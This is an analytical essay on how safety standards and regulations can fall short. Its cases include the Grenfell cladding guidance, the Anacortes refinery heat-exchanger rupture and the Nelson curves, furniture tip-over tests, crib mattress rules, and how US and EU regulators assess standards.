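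The law was brief. Requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations said that external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", having regard to the building's height, use and position. The detail was in Approved Document B, government guidance that relied on British Standard tests to decide which materials were acceptable but was not itself a consensus standard. Builders did not have to follow the guidance. Following it did not prove that they had met the law, but they could use their compliance in court as evidence in their favour.

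For a tall building the guidance offered two routes. A builder could have the whole wall system tested at full scale under BS 8414, or could choose the materials one by one. On the second route, two paragraphs mattered:

- Paragraph 12.6 said that the external *surface* of a wall more than 18 metres above the ground should meet a rating called Class 0, or a European alternative.
- Paragraph 12.7 said that "any insulation product, filler material (not including gaskets, sealants and similar) etc." should be of limited combustibility, a stricter grade.

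If the plastic core counted as "filler material", the guidance had advised against these panels since 2006, when that term was added to the paragraph. Otherwise, a panel needed only a Class 0 surface.

According to Building's *Fire safety lead tells Grenfell Inquiry that wording of guidance on cladding*, the government insisted after the fire on the strict reading, that "filler" had been intended to cover cladding panels as well as insulation. Many in the industry replied that the guidance required only Class 0. Inside Housing reported that the correct reading could be crucial in deciding who was liable for hundreds of other towers.

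Moore-Bick and colleagues rejected the government's reading. They reasoned that "filler", in a list that also mentions gaskets and sealants, naturally means something like expanding foam, which fills gaps left during construction, whereas a panel's core is an integral part of a finished product. They had also seen no evidence that anyone in the building industry called such a core "filler" before the fire. The paragraph's heading also supported their view because it referred only to insulation. The official Anthony Burd apologised for the heading at the hearings.

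Lawyers for some of the bereaved, survivors and residents also argued for a broader reading, under which every material in the outer wall of a tall building had to be of limited combustibility. An expert witness, Beryl Menzies, agreed. The Building Control Alliance, which represents the people who check building work, apparently took the same view in a 2014 guidance note. Moore-Bick and colleagues found nothing in the wording to support this reading, and observed that its supporters' only reason for it was that it would give effect to B4(1).

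The Inquiry's interpretation is persuasive, especially on how the industry used the word, but it is not binding. Moore-Bick and colleagues noted that the Inquiries Act forbids them to rule on legal liability, which is for the courts. Designers had been applying the word for a decade before the Inquiry, set up after a disaster, gave an authoritative opinion on its meaning.

The dispute over "filler" also does not explain the whole failure. Burd and a second official, Brian Martin, told the Inquiry that panels of this type breached B4(1) whatever the guidance said, though Martin could not explain why the guidance appeared to allow them. An expert report described by Inside Housing, which dismissed the ministers' argument, concluded that the panels on Grenfell Tower did not reach Class 0. If so, the building also broke the weaker of the two rules.

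### What Class 0 meant

Class 0 sounds like a grade in a British Standard, but the 1985 guidance stated that no British Standard test identified it. The government had assembled it from two tests in the BS 476 series. Part 7 measures how far flame spreads across a surface, and Part 6 measures how much a material contributes to the growth of a fire. From 1985 a material, or the surface of a composite product, qualified in either of two ways:

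1. It consisted entirely of materials of limited combustibility.
2. It achieved Class 1 in the Part 7 test, and in the Part 6 test scored no more than 12 on the main index and no more than 6 on a sub-index.

The 1985 definition gave precise figures, but it dropped the requirement in the 1972 and 1976 regulations that laboratories test a surface together with whatever it was bonded to. Moore-Bick and colleagues pointed out that a reader might therefore think a panel with a combustible core could qualify because its thin metal face did.

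The rating also did not match the legal requirement it was supposed to support. The 1992 guidance defined Class 0 under the heading "Internal linings", as the top grade for materials that line a room, whereas B4(1) was about fire spreading up the outside of a building. Burd could not explain why officials had thought a standard for linings appropriate for external walls. Many people in the construction industry believed that a Class 0 panel was safe on any building.

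The government had evidence against that belief by 2001. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran a full-scale test of a wall system that used a Class 0 panel with a polyethylene core. The system exceeded the external temperature limit within three minutes, and after five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test facility. Yet BRE's report to the government said only that the performance of such products might need further consideration, given the guidance's use of Class 0.

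The department did not publish the results or warn the industry. Moore-Bick and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate suppression and thought officials had shelved the results and forgotten them.

The guidance then became less clear. Its 1992 and 2000 editions had warned that combustible cladding might be dangerous in a tall building even if the surface had the right rating. The 2006 edition, which introduced the term "filler material", kept the general warning but dropped the part about the rating. The government removed Class 0 from its guidance on external walls in December 2018, according to Building's *'Class 0' rating was used for external walls until 2018*.

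### The case for open terms

Some vagueness is deliberate. A law that requires "good engineering practice" can become more demanding as engineers learn more, without being amended. Vague wording also suits workplaces and buildings that differ too much for a single specification. Moore-Bick and colleagues assumed that this was why B4(1) included the word "adequately". Even on an all-concrete tower, flames leaving one window can reach the flat above, so a duty to prevent all spread would be unrealistic. The government removed the idea of adequacy in 1991, leaving a duty to "resist the spread of fire", but restored it in 1999.

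OSHA's experience gives this defence some support. Under the 2016 memorandum, an employer whose chosen practice leaves some hazards uncontrolled is expected to adopt further practices to control them, including its own if necessary. OSHA has also decided that particular provisions in published documents were no longer good practice. If those documents had been incorporated by reference, it would have had to amend a regulation to drop the provisions. An undefined term can therefore close a gap in coverage that a fixed citation would leave open, though the memoranda are statements of policy and contain no figures on how often this happens or whether it prevents accidents.

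The words "generally accepted" limit the benefit because they tie the duty to what most of the industry already does, and an industry can be slow to change. Gas blows were still the most common way to clean pipes at the time of the Kleen Energy explosion, so an inspector relying only on a test of general acceptance would have struggled to condemn them.

The undefined term left room for designers at Grenfell Tower to adopt better practice as knowledge improved. In 2013 BRE published a new edition of its guide to fire in external walls, which warned that panels with good surface ratings could carry a fire up a building once they were burning. The Building Control Alliance's 2014 note made clear that a surface rating did not mean a material would not burn. Designers could have acted on both documents without a change in the law, and B4(1) arguably obliged them to.

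Many construction professionals had stopped reading the open term. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that they routinely treated Approved Document B as a definitive list of what the law required. Broad language made them uncomfortable, and many lacked the competence to use it to choose materials. The Building Act encouraged the habit by letting them rely on the guidance in court. Those who defend open terms assume that competent people will interpret them and that somebody will check the result, but neither assumption was safe in this case.

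According to the government, the term "filler material" was meant to exclude a specific type of product from tall buildings. Vagueness has no advantage in a provision with that purpose, and naming the cores of composite panels would have taken only a few words.

### The two-assessor test

Drafters can look for these faults before a text gains legal force by testing whether two competent assessors, given the same facts, would reach the same verdict. The committee describes a borderline case on paper, such as a panel with a Class 0 surface and a plastic core on a 30-metre block of flats. Two assessors judge it separately, and each reports a verdict and the words in the text they based it on. If they disagree, those words need a definition, or the law needs to specify who decides.

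Software assessors are familiar with this kind of disagreement. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, Fusani and Lami (2014) drew on years of assessments at an Italian research institute and reported that independent evaluators each interpret conformity in their own way. They thought ambiguities in the software part of ISO 26262, the car electronics standard, risked "much variability in conformance determination". They also listed conflicting interpretations of a label called "Safety Integrity Level 0", which had led developers to treat software that affected safety as an ordinary quality matter. The paper omits details because of confidentiality agreements and does not count how often evaluators disagreed, so its evidence is the testimony of experienced assessors.

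A count of how often assessors agree should allow for chance. Suppose two assessors each pass 80 of 100 products and give the same verdict on 80. If each had passed 80% at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (64 passes and 4 failures). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (80 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Easy cases inflate the raw figure, so borderline cases are more useful.

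"Filler material" fails the test, since ministers, an expert witness and the Inquiry all explained paragraph 12.7 differently. OSHA's treatment of "should not" also fails, unless both assessors have the same memorandum. Assessors would disagree about "adequately" too, but a fuller list of what they must consider may be a better remedy there than a definition. B4(1) mentions the height, use and position of the building, and Moore-Bick and colleagues thought the type of occupants, the alarms and the means of escape also mattered.

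Assessors might agree more often on the Part 6 and Part 7 scores behind Class 0 than on an undefined term. Two laboratories that tested the same complete panel in the same way could easily agree that it passed, as the panel in the 2001 research did before it burned violently at full scale. Agreement between assessors shows that a requirement is clear, but the requirement can still be too weak.

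## Can a product meet every requirement and still be dangerous?

On 2 April 2010 a heat exchanger burst at the Tesoro oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and killed seven workers. An industry document covered that type of equipment and described the kind of damage that destroyed it. The document also set a clear limit, but the limit was too lenient. A clear requirement can also fail because its test does not resemble real use, or because it relies on a warning where a safer design was possible.

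### How hydrogen weakened the steel at Anacortes

The exchanger belonged to a unit that uses hydrogen to remove sulphur and other impurities from naphtha, a petroleum liquid used to make petrol. Two rows of three exchangers preheated the naphtha. Workers were restarting one row after cleaning when exchanger E, in the other row, ruptured. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500°F escaped and caught fire.

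The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which also investigated Kleen Energy, attributed the rupture to "high temperature hydrogen attack" in *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014). The damage develops in four steps:

1. Hydrogen molecules split at the hot steel wall into single atoms, which are small enough to move into the metal.
2. The hydrogen reacts with carbon in the steel and forms methane. The loss of carbon weakens the steel.
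3. Methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds up inside the wall and opens tiny fissures.
4. Over years the fissures join into cracks, until the wall can burst.

The damage in exchanger E was beside the welds, where welding had probably left stress in the steel. Heat treatment after welding relieves this stress, but the American boiler code did not require it for these exchangers, and the welds were never heat-treated. In a matching exchanger that did not burst, one crack ran more than halfway around the shell and more than a third of the way through the wall.

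### The Nelson curves

Refiners predict hydrogen attack with a graph in API's Recommended Practice 941 (RP 941). It plots temperature against hydrogen partial pressure, which is the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen. Each type of steel has its own line, called a Nelson curve. Attack is possible above the curve and not predicted below it. Carbon steel, the main material of exchanger E, has the lowest curve because it is the most vulnerable.

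George Nelson drew the first curves in 1949 from the experience of operating plants, and the industry has adjusted them since. The curves mark where companies have reported damage so far. Reporting is voluntary, and on its form API asks for only the average and maximum temperatures and a single hydrogen pressure. Nobody found Nelson's original data after his death. API's 2008 technical report on RP 941 warned engineers not to expect "a simple boundary between safe and unsafe operating conditions".

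Tesoro's outside experts assessed exchanger E at the temperature and hydrogen pressure its designers had expected, 504°F and 291 psi, which put it below the curve. In service, deposits built up inside the exchangers and changed how much heat they transferred, but Tesoro had no instruments measuring the temperature between them. When the CSB put the same design figures into a second API method, RP 581, the exchanger scored 4.53, exactly where the "low susceptibility" band begins.

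The CSB then used process-simulation software to estimate the real conditions.

| Part of the exchanger | Estimated conditions | Hydrogen attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest section, lined with stainless steel | At times above the carbon steel curve | None found |
| Weld next to the hottest section | Just below the curve | Extensive |
| Coolest damaged area | Up to 120°F below the curve | Present |

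Better temperature data would have made some difference. Tesoro's own procedure required inspecting equipment for hydrogen attack if it operated within 25°F of the curve, as the hottest section did. But inspectors can easily miss the early fissures, which are microscopic and confined to small areas. And even exact temperatures would have put the welds that burst on the safe side of the curve.

The 120°F figure is uncertain because the CSB had to assume how the deposits were distributed and had enough data to model only 2007 to 2010, although the exchanger dated from the early 1970s. Hotter conditions in earlier years might explain some of the damage. Reports from other refineries are stronger evidence against the curve. The CSB learned of at least eight recent cases in which ExxonMobil, Valero, Shell or ConocoPhillips reported hydrogen attack in equipment operating below the curve.

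RP 941 mattered legally because Washington State enforces a version of OSHA's process safety rule, which requires companies to follow good engineering practice. State inspectors audited this unit in March 2009, a year before the explosion. Exchanger E was a central part of the audit, but the inspectors found nothing about it that they could cite as a violation.

### How API revised the curve

The CSB asked API to prohibit carbon steel in equipment that runs above 400°F with more than 50 psi of hydrogen. It also wanted API to require companies to verify actual operating conditions and use more resistant steels wherever feasible.

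The eighth edition of API's RP 941, *Steels for Hydrogen Service at Elevated Temperatures and Pressures in Petroleum Refineries* (2016), instead added a lower curve for carbon steel that has been welded but not heat-treated. Robert Steinberg of the refiner Motiva put the new curve about 50°F below the old one in a discussion published by the refiners' association AFPM. The CSB explained in a safety alert that API had drawn the new curve below 13 newly reported failures, but not below every condition estimated at Anacortes.

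API replied that companies keep a further 50°F margin below the curve when they design equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that RP 941 does not state this figure, and that a design margin does not protect existing equipment, where years of exposure make a rupture more likely. The board closed its recommendation as "unacceptable action" in July 2016.

The margin also looks too small by the Board's estimates. The new curve and the margin together would put the limit about 100°F below the old curve, but the coolest damaged area was up to 120°F below the old curve. API may have had reason to trust reported failures more than simulated temperatures, particularly as Tesoro had not formally reported its failure. But because seven people died, the uncertainty seems a better reason to lower the limit further than to leave the case out.

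The curve may also have failed to account for time in service. Sutton reports in *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves* that the 2016 curve corresponds to roughly 20 years of service, after which equipment operating below it may still be at risk. Exchanger E had been in use for about 38 years. Sutton's firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it helped develop the new curves and sells assessments based on them, but the conclusion is consistent with how the damage accumulates.

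When Sutton wrote, a ninth edition with curves for different lengths of service had passed its committee ballot. API intended those curves for choosing materials for new equipment. Guidance on judging old equipment was to go into a separate document, API 579, which did not yet cover hydrogen attack.

### Dressers that passed the tip-over test

A toddler who wants something from the top of a dresser may pull out the drawers and climb them like stairs. If the dresser falls forward, it can crush or suffocate the child. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted about 200 deaths of American children in tip-overs of dressers and similar furniture between 2000 and early 2022. It also estimated that these tip-overs sent around 5,000 people a year to emergency departments.

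ASTM wrote its voluntary standard F2057 to address dresser tip-overs. In the standard's older test, the tester stood an empty dresser on a hard, level floor, opened one drawer and hung 50 pounds on the front of that drawer, roughly the weight of a heavy five-year-old. In another test, the tester opened all the drawers without adding weight. But at home, a dresser holds clothes and often stands on carpet, and a child may open several drawers before climbing.

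A dresser that tips forward pivots on its front feet. The turning effect of a weight, called its *moment*, is the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from those feet. Weight behind the feet keeps the dresser upright, while weight in front of them pulls it over.

A hypothetical dresser weighs 100 pounds, and its centre of gravity is 9 inches behind the front feet when the drawers are shut. Each of its four drawers weighs 10 pounds and slides out 12 inches, so a child or a test weight on the front of an open drawer is 12 inches in front of the feet. In the home, each drawer holds 8 pounds of clothes, whose centre is 4 inches in front of the feet when the drawer is open.

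| Moment, in pound-inches | Test: one empty drawer open, 50-pound weight | Home: four full drawers open, 30-pound child |
|---|---|---|
| Dresser with drawers shut | +900 | +900 |
| Drawers slid forward | −120 | −480 |
| Clothes in open drawers | 0 | −128 |
| Weight on the drawer front | −600 | −360 |
| Total | +180, stands | −68, falls |

The dresser stays upright under a 50-pound weight in the laboratory but falls on a 30-pound child at home. Without the clothes, it would have stayed upright by a margin of 60 pound-inches. Carpet makes tipping more likely if the front feet sink into it. With a centre of gravity 24 inches above the floor, a forward lean of just one degree would reduce the moment keeping this dresser upright by about another 40 pound-inches. A climbing child also pulls outward on the drawers, which adds to the tipping moment.

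The example uses invented dimensions, so it shows how a dresser could pass the test and still tip over, but not how many do. Estimating how many deaths a test fails to prevent requires accident data or a simulation, such as the one CPSC staff used for portable generators.

In 2022 Congress passed the STURDY Act, short for "Stop Tip-overs of Unstable, Risky Dressers on Youth". According to the CPSC, a voluntary standard could become mandatory under the Act only if it required tests of clothing storage units on carpet, with loaded drawers and with several drawers open, and tests that simulated children of up to 60 pounds interacting with the units. The aim was to protect children up to six years old.

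ASTM revised F2057, and in April 2023 the CPSC voted 3 to 1 to adopt the new edition, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Finally Provides Regulatory Certainty on Clothing Storage Units* (2023). The adopting rule, CPSC (2023), replaced a rule that the agency had written itself the previous November but that never took effect. According to the CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* page, the requirements apply only to free-standing units made after 1 September 2023 that are at least 27 inches tall, weigh at least 30 pounds and enclose at least 3.2 cubic feet.

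The benefit of the new conditions depends partly on whether a test combines them. The imaginary dresser would stay upright with 60 pounds on one empty drawer, even with the one-degree lean. It would also stay upright with all four full drawers open and no child. It falls only when the child, the clothes and the open drawers are combined, so a laboratory that tested them one at a time could still pass it.

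### When a warning stands in for a safer design

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls". Removing the hazard through design ranks highest. Procedures and warnings rank low because they work only if people follow them every time.

A label with instructions to fix a dresser to the wall may save a child, but only if the parents read it, have the tools and are allowed to drill. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2022), the rule that never took effect, required a minimum level of stability as well as labels and a tag with stability data. A design change can do far more than a label. If a catch let only one drawer of the imaginary dresser open at a time, the clothes in the closed drawers would help to hold it up. It would then have 940 pound-inches of resistance to tipping, against the 360 that a 30-pound child would exert.

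At Anacortes, a low-ranking measure put more people in danger. The exchangers often leaked during start-up, and the leaks sometimes caught fire. Tesoro tried and failed to fix the leaks, and the refinery came to rely on workers with steam hoses to suppress them. The start-up procedure called for one outside operator. On the night of the explosion, seven people were there, partly to deal with leaks and partly to operate hard-to-turn valves, and all seven died.

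Tesoro later installed exchangers made partly of more resistant steel, with extra instruments. The whole unit now shuts down for cleaning, so nobody has to restart one row while the other is running.

### What a process standard can certify

A *performance requirement* sets a result the product must achieve. F2057, for example, requires a dresser to stay upright under a stated load. A *process requirement* sets steps the firm must take, such as listing its hazards, choosing safeguards and reviewing them at set intervals. An auditor can confirm that the firm took those steps, but that check doesn't establish that the product is safe. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly a process standard.

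Washington's process safety rule required refineries to carry out hazard analyses, and Anacortes had a long record of them:

- In 1996 Shell, which then owned the refinery, listed its inspection programme as a safeguard against hydrogen attack. Nobody ever inspected exchanger E for it. Tesoro's own *Anacortes NHT Investigation Report* (2011) confirms that the damage went undetected until the failure.
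- In 2006 Tesoro stopped reviewing its corrosion controls as part of the analysis, noting that the review was "not a legal requirement".
- In February 2010, 38 days before the explosion, a new analysis identified hydrogen attack as a possible hazard for the exchanger's inner tubes but missed it for the outer shell, which burst.

The analysts had worked from a list of standing assumptions, including that earlier engineers had chosen the right materials. The CSB pointed out that the rule required employers to address how they controlled hazards but not whether the controls worked. An analysis could therefore satisfy the law and still miss a major hazard.

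Two analyses that both count as complete can also differ greatly in quality. A 2007 audit compared the 2006 study of this unit with a study of a unit about half as complex at the same refinery. The study of the simpler unit had examined four times as many accident scenarios and made nearly 15 times as many recommendations.

Supporters of process requirements can reply that companies that follow good procedures find hazards that no fixed test covers. A furniture maker that watched how children use its dressers could have discovered the problem of full, open drawers long before ASTM changed its test. At Anacortes, Tesoro spent two months after the explosion studying hazardous equipment that workers start and stop more often than the unit around it, and produced 53 recommendations. It also changed its procedure in 2012 so that analysts could challenge any assumption. The number of recommendations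 suggests that a more thorough analysis could have found more before the explosion, though it doesn't show how much safer the refinery became.

The reply is persuasive about good procedures, but a certificate may not distinguish them from poor ones. The CSB proposed making firms show the regulator that they had reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and letting the regulator reject their evidence, including any weak industry standard they relied on. Inspectors would need to be able to judge the engineering. At the time of the CSB's report, Washington had four process safety specialists for nearly 270 sites, and only one of the four was a chemical engineer.

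## How do regulators check a standard before adopting it?

A regulator can catch a weak requirement, such as the lenient Nelson curve used at Anacortes, when deciding whether to give a standard legal force. American agencies mostly compare the standard's text with injury records or their own statutes. The European Commission compares it with the legal requirements the standard is meant to support.

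### Why American agencies refuse standards

An agency that prefers its own rule to an available consensus standard must give its reasons, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects every year. The agency names its rule, lists the standards it considered and briefly explains its choice.

The *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counted 83 such rules still in use in fiscal year 2024, two of them new. The count leaves out the Defense Department and NASA, which report differently. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) reported 45 such rules for 2008, with no new ones and 634 new uses of consensus standards, and took this as a sign that the 1995 law was working.

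The totals are rough. Reczek's web abstract (2026) for the same 2024 report gives six new rules and 81 older ones. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's return gives a total of zero above a table that lists three.

The reasons are more informative. The examples below come from NIST's *FY 2011 Government Unique Standards used in lieu of Voluntary Consensus Standards* and from the 2008 and 2016 editions of that list.

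| Type of reason | Standard refused | What the agency found |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard not addressed | ASTM C110 and C737, on limestone for coal mines | Neither deals with the specific hazard in the agency's rule |
| Dangerous option allowed | ANSI Z4.3, on toilets without sewers | It permits incinerating toilets, which could start a fire in a mine |
| Too weak | ASTM E1132, on silica dust at work | Medical checks start at 120 days a year above the exposure limit; OSHA wanted them at 30 days at half the limit |
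| Too vague | ASTM D3154, on gas flow in ducts | It is "too general, too broad, or not sufficiently detailed" to assure compliance |
| Wrong measurement | ASTM E1211, on finding leaks by sound | It detects a leak but can't tell whether the gas is one the rule controls |
| Scope too narrow | Six standards on electrical and related work | No single one covers all the workplaces OSHA regulates |
| Not ready | A standard on hearing aids and wireless phones | The committee had not finished it when the agency issued its rule |

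Mine operators spread powdered limestone, called "rock dust", over coal dust so that the limestone smothers the flame if an explosion stirs up both. The ASTM documents specify the limestone and how to test it, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration was regulating how much of the dust in a mine must be incombustible. An operator could therefore buy limestone that met the specification and still spread too little.

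An incinerating toilet may be acceptable on a building site, but underground it could ignite coal or gas. The mine agency also worried that other permitted designs could overflow or let sewage seep into groundwater. A regulator can't rely on another agency's approval of a standard unless the conditions of use are the same.

OSHA's most common reason for writing its own rule instead of adopting a consensus standard is that "no single standard" is enough. This is weaker evidence of a gap in the standards than its other reasons. OSHA drew on six standards for its electrical rule and 16 for its rule on construction cranes, and argued that one government rule would burden employers less than buying and using several documents. The six electrical standards might together cover every hazard, but an employer who followed only one of them could miss some.

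Rejecting a standard does not always make the law stricter. The federal road safety agency rejected two standards on vehicle windows partly because they tested resistance to a blow from outside, whereas its rule was meant to keep passengers from being thrown out. But it also declined to add a tighter limit on the gap at the window, 40 mm instead of 100 mm, because it saw no proven safety need and the glass would have been expensive.

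These reports contain little about the standards that agencies accept. An agency explains its decision only when it rejects a standard, and Reczek reproduces a form that tells agencies not to list rules for which no similar standard exists. The count therefore omits hazards that no committee has addressed, as well as many cases in which an agency adopts a standard and corrects it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 list includes its rules on candle wicks, bunk beds and battery packaging, but not its rule on crib mattresses, even though the agency had found the ASTM standard inadequate for the deadliest hazards.

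### When the Consumer Product Safety Commission must defer

For most products, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires the Commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if two conditions hold:

- Compliance with the standard would eliminate the risk of injury or adequately reduce it.
- Substantial compliance with the standard is likely.

The Commission can regulate only if it finds that the available standard would not adequately reduce the risk or that substantial compliance is unlikely. According to NIST, it found both for candle wicks with a lead core, the first because the standard was technically unsound. The Commission banned the wicks in 2003.

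The test allows some danger to remain, because "adequately" and "substantial" both mean less than "completely". It also gives manufacturers a reason to agree on a voluntary standard and follow it, since a good enough standard prevents a federal rule.

Under the 2008 statute on durable baby products, which governed the inclined sleepers, a good voluntary standard becomes the federal rule. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must assess the standard with consumer groups, manufacturers and independent experts, and it can tighten any part without showing that the standard as a whole has failed.

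Much therefore depends on which test applies. Congress did not list crib mattresses among the durable baby products in the 2008 statute. In 2015 the president of the group Keeping Babies Safe and the mother of a child who had died petitioned for a ban on extra mattresses for play yards, which are portable cots, often with mesh sides. The Commission's staff wanted to work on the voluntary standards first, but any change to the mattress standard would have remained voluntary. In 2017 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to start work on a binding rule under the statute, and the final rule added crib mattresses to the list.

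### From incident reports to a stricter mattress standard

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Crib Mattresses* (2022) shows the procedure in unusual detail. Staff collected 494 reports from January 2010 to April 2021, including 139 deaths, and sorted them by hazard. For each hazard, they looked for the clauses of ASTM F2933-21 that addressed it and rated those clauses adequate or inadequate.

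| Hazard | Deaths | Other reports | What the ASTM text offered | What the Commission added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby found lying on its front | 75 | 3 | A warning label | A firmness test and a revised label |
| Baby caught in a gap beside the mattress | 31 | 91 | Limits on size | A test with a sheet on; size limits for more types of mattress |
| Baby's face in the mattress | 16 | 1 | A warning label | A firmness test and a revised label |
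| Mattress too soft | 0 | 55 | Nothing | A firmness test |
| Coil or spring sticking out | 0 | 128 | A ban on sharp points | A repeated-impact test |
| Mattress falling apart | 0 | 18 | Rules on stitching and small parts | Nothing, since staff rated the text adequate |

The other 17 deaths involved several possible causes or a crib mattress in a play yard. Staff rated the ASTM text inadequate for the three deadliest hazards, which account for 122 of the 139 reported deaths (88%), though the text might still have prevented some of those 122.

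Two of the additions bring the test closer to real use. A new mattress has no sharp points, so it complies with the ban on them, but a spring may break after a child has jumped on the mattress for months. To simulate this, the Commission's test drops a 30-pound weight on the mattress 250 times in four locations.

Under the ASTM standard, laboratories also measured the mattress without a sheet, though 84% of parents in a 2013 survey used a fitted sheet. Staff found that a tight sheet could pull in the corners and open a gap. Laboratories must now fit a cotton sheet, shrunk by two washes, and measure the corners. The gap limit is based on the head breadth of very small babies, about 3.66 inches, with a safety margin.

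ASTM members objected that sheets vary too much for a fair test. The Commission rejected this objection, reasoning that a mattress should not let a poor sheet create a dangerous gap. Members also thought the proposed method penalised larger mattresses, because it assumed that every mattress left the maximum permitted gap. The Commission accepted this objection and changed the method to measure from the corner of the largest crib the law allows.

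The staff tested 11 mattresses, all larger than the minimum size, and none failed the sheet test, even in the harsher version in the proposal. The test may keep worse products off the market in future, but these results don't show that it would remove any from sale now.

The firmness test came from a different comparison. Staff compared the ASTM text with a European standard and an Australian and New Zealand one, both of which included a firmness test, and borrowed the Australian and New Zealand method. Comparing a standard with a foreign one is an easy way to find an omission, provided that the foreign committee has noticed the hazard.

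The number of deaths the firmness test will prevent is uncertain. No death report listed a witness, and the records of the 75 babies found on their fronts don't show whether their faces were touching the mattress. Soft surfaces are plausibly dangerous for a baby in that position, but the incident data alone can't establish that they caused these deaths. Reports also arrive late. When the Commission proposed the rule in 2020, it knew of four deaths from 2019. By the time it issued the final rule, it knew of 17 from that year.

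The Commission approved the rule 4 to 0 in January 2022, and it took effect that August. The legal requirements are the 2021 ASTM edition plus the agency's modifications, so a manufacturer must read both.

### Conditions and partial recognition

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopts engineering codes from ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, for the design, inspection and testing of reactor components. Its staff review each new edition and propose which parts to incorporate by reference. If they find a provision unacceptable or incomplete, they attach a condition, which becomes law with the code after public comment. A condition may forbid or restrict the use of a clause, or add a requirement.

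One long-standing condition concerns the concrete containment, the thick structure around a reactor meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Inspectors following the ASME code examine the concrete they can reach, but some of it is buried or covered. The condition requires the plant's operator to evaluate the inaccessible concrete whenever the accessible concrete shows signs that the rest could be damaged. The agency can therefore close this gap without writing its own inspection code.

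The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach to ASME's "code cases", which are optional alternatives to the main text. It publishes lists of the cases it has accepted, accepted with conditions or not approved, so an engineer can look up a rejected alternative and the agency's objection to it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a lighter method for medical devices. It may recognise all, part or none of a standard. When seeking permission to sell a device, a manufacturer that meets the recognised part can file a declaration of conformity in place of some of the test data. Anyone may ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and the agency must reply within 60 days with its reasons. When the FDA recognises only part of a standard, its public database lists the excluded clauses and the reasons for excluding them.

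Suppose a standard for catheters contains a good strength test but a poor test for toxic residues. The FDA can recognise only the strength test. The manufacturer then has to provide other evidence that the catheter is chemically safe, which a reviewer will judge.

When nuclear regulators attach a condition to a standard, they specify how every operator must address a gap in it. Partial recognition of a device standard only prevents manufacturers from using the unrecognized part as a shortcut through review, so reviewers must address the gap separately for each device. This suits a field with thousands of different products, but it makes protection depend more on the individual reviewer.

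### The EU's mapping annex

A European harmonised standard ends with an annex, usually labelled ZA, that matches its clauses to the law's requirements. If a law requires a machine to stop safely when its power fails, for example, the annex might list that requirement beside clause 5.3, on emergency brakes. If the annex lists no clause beside a requirement, complying with the standard gives no presumption of conformity with that requirement.

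The committee that wrote the standard also drafts the annex, so an entry stating that clause 5.3 covers the requirement is the committee's own claim. Someone still has to check whether the brakes specified in clause 5.3 would stop the machine.

EN ISO 14971:2012, the European edition of the international standard on risk management for medical devices, shows how candid such an annex can be. It left the main text of the 2007 international standard unchanged. Its new annexes, one for each of the three EU directives on medical devices, listed seven "content deviations" between the standard and the law:

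1. The standard let manufacturers disregard negligible risks. The directives required them to reduce every risk.
2. The standard let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable before reducing them. The directives did not.
3. The standard's guidance allowed manufacturers to consider cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk. The directives required reduction "as far as possible".
4. The standard required manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits only in some cases. The directives required it in all.
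5. The standard let manufacturers stop adding safeguards once they judged a risk acceptable. The directives required them to go on.
6. The standard spoke of safety "by design". The directives also included construction.
7. The standard counted information for users as a way to reduce risk. The directives required manufacturers to tell users about the risk that remained, but gave no credit for doing so.

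The deviation on cost concerned the standard's guidance, which described reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" and included economics in practicability. For example, a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein might have a valve that can stick open and cause an overdose. A second valve would prevent this but add €30 to the price of each pump.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer could estimate that the valve sticks once in a million treatments, record that €30 a pump is too much to spend on so small a risk, and leave the second valve out. An auditor would find the risk file complete. Under the directives, the manufacturer could omit the second valve if it didn't work or created a worse danger, but not because of its cost, so the pump would fail to meet the law even though it conformed to the text of the standard.

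After Anacortes, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board proposed the same phrase as a stricter duty for refineries, but European officials found it too weak for medical devices because their law required more. Whether a standard has a gap depends partly on how much the law requires.

Taken literally, the directives required too much. A manufacturer can nearly always add another safeguard, and a second valve could itself jam and cut off the drug. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices addressed this by defining the duty as reducing risk "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", but it still did not mention cost.

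The 2012 annexes identified real differences, but the correction was at the back of a document whose main text still contradicted it. An engineer working from the international edition would not have seen the annexes.

### The European assessment checklist

The Commission also has drafts assessed against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The committee's secretary sends the completed checklist with the draft before the public enquiry or the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Presentation of the new EC/HAS ESOs Common checklist* (2023) says that headquarters will reject a draft without the checklist.

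Outside consultants, known as HAS consultants, usually assess standards under a European Commission contract. CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* dates the current arrangement to August 2022. For AI standards, the Commission is relying on its own staff, who first tried the criteria on the drafts in February 2025. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman summarises six of them.

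| Criterion | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| 1.2.13 | The requirements are coherent with EU legislation |
| 1.2.14 | The wording is clear and leaves no room for arbitrary choices |
| 1.2.15 and 1.2.16 | The standard does not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably |
| 1.2.17 | The tests are reproducible and suitable for showing compliance with the law objectively |
| 1.2.18 | The requirements concern the product's design and properties, not the firm's competence or resources |

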